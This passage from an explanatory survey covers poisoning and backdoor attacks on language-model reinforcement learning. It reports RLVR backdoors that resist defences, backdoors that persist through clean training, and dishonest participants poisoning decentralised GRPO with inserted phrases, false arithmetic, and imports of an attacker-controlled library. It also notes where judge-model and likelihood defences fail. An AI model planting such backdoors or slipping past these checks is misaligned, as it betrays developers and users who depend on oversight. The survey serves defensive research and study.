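Guo and colleagues compared this backdoor with one they planted by supervised fine-tuning on 200 poisoned examples. They applied four defences to Qwen2.5-3B, two that change the prompt to make the model behave more safely and two that target backdoors specifically.

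| Defence | Method | Success, fine-tuning backdoor | Success, RLVR backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 78.8% | 68.9% |
| RPO | adds optimised protective text to the prompt | 77.5% | 61.5% |
| Self-Reminder | tells the model in the prompt to respond responsibly | 68.0% | 56.5% |
| CleanGen | replaces suspicious words while the model writes | 28.5% | 57.0% |
| CROW | retrains the model to keep its layers' outputs consistent | 23.5% | 61.0% |

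The two backdoor defences cut the fine-tuning backdoor's success by more than half but had little effect on the RLVR backdoor. Guo and colleagues explain that fine-tuning teaches a shallow association between trigger and response, whereas reinforcement learning changes how the model decides. This explanation fits their results on harmful agent and coding tasks unlike those in training, where the RLVR backdoor succeeded 82% of the time and the fine-tuning backdoor 39%.

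None of the four defences screens the training data, which may be the easiest place to stop the attack. Harmful requests belong in a dataset for teaching refusals but stand out among maths problems. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their trigger is a long set of instructions, which makes it easier to detect than the short triggers used in fine-tuning attacks. A developer could also have a second model read each response and withhold the reward from harmful ones, which would remove the incentive the attack depends on.

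### Clean training after a backdoor

A developer may also start from someone else's model that already contains a backdoor. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, studied this for agents that write software. Clean fine-tuning weakened the backdoors substantially, but the reinforcement learning that followed often preserved what was left and sometimes strengthened it. On a 7-billion-parameter model, an attack designed to persist raised the success rate after fine-tuning from 20% to 74%, and the rate after both stages from 20% to 76%.

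By contrast, clean PPO almost eliminated a backdoor in the earlier study by Sanderson and colleagues. The rewards probably explain the difference. Training on preferences for harmless answers penalises harmful ones, whereas a reward for completing a software task doesn't depend on whether the model also does something harmful. The poisoned customer-service agent in the previous section kept its backdoor through GRPO for the same reason.

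Backdoors from poisoned pretraining text can last through post-training. In one run in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), the backdoor's success rate over 32 attempts per prompt was 22.5% after fine-tuning, 24.2% after DPO and 20.0% after GRPO.

### Training with untrusted participants

Generating responses takes much of the computing time in GRPO, and several computers can share the work by exchanging only text. In decentralised training, independent participants each generate some of the responses, send them to everyone else and update their own copies of the model on the combined set. In *Hail to the Thief*, Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025) tested what a dishonest participant can do by sending poisoned responses.

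The attacker writes a correct solution and adds something unwanted to it. Suppose four participants each write three of the 12 responses to a maths problem, and the three honest participants solve it a third of the time. Six responses are then correct, three of them the attacker's. Each correct response has an advantage of 1, and each wrong one has −1, so half of the responses that training reinforces contain the attacker's addition. Every reward is genuine, as with the supplied game-playing opponent in SCAB.

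Blagoev and colleagues ran four attacks on models with 1.5 billion parameters, with one dishonest participant in four:

- In the first, the attacker inserted an irrelevant phrase into the reasoning. Almost all of the honest models' responses contained the phrase within 40 training steps.
- Another attack taught a false piece of arithmetic, which appeared in about 90% of the relevant responses.
- An attack on coding tasks made the models import a software library that an attacker could control. It succeeded more than half the time, and the attacker could make the library malicious after the model was in use.
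- The last attack submitted needlessly long correct solutions, which more than doubled the length of the models' responses and so raised the cost of running them.

The attacker needs more influence if everyone answers the same prompts, because honest responses then appear in every group. The phrase attack failed when the dishonest share was very low. If each participant instead chooses prompts and writes the whole group of responses, the attacker controls all the rewards in its own groups. The arithmetic attack remained almost as effective at lower shares in this setting. Withholding the correct answers from participants didn't stop the two attacks tested this way. The attackers generated many solutions and used the most common answer instead.

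One proposed defence checks whether the shared model could have written each response, by requiring every word to be among the 50 that the model ranks as most likely at that point. This stopped the phrase and library attacks, but not the false arithmetic, because the wrong number was a plausible next word. It also accepted the long solutions, because the model itself had written them. The defence works only if all participants have the same model.

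In the other defence, a separate language model with 14 billion parameters checks every response, and the reward is set to zero if the model finds anything malicious. This also stopped the phrase and library attacks. The false arithmetic spread until about step 50, after which the honest models unlearned it. The long solutions again got past the defence, and Blagoev and colleagues suggest a length limit for each task.

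When asked to reason before deciding, the judge accepted 1.5% of the responses with false arithmetic and 3.8% of those with the phrase, but it also rejected a quarter of the honest solutions. Without the reasoning, it accepted 95% of honest solutions and 86% of responses with the phrase. A larger judge with 32 billion parameters accepted 37% of the responses with the phrase, apparently because it concentrated on the mathematics. None of the attackers knew about the defences or tried to deceive the judge, so it would probably do worse against attackers who did.

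### Confirmed incidents

None of the studies in this section reports a confirmed case of poisoning in the reinforcement learning of a deployed language model. All the results come from models that researchers trained for their experiments, the largest with 14 billion parameters. Blagoev and colleagues wrote in late 2025 that a few decentralised systems were running as tests, and that they knew of no active system that paid its participants. Such payments would give attackers a financial motive.

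The lack of reported attacks is weak evidence that none has happened, because a backdoored model can pass ordinary tests until someone uses the trigger. Attackers could poison human feedback, and Rando and Tramèr warned in 2023 that poisoned preferences would be harder to catch if developers automatically trained on feedback from millions of chatbot users.
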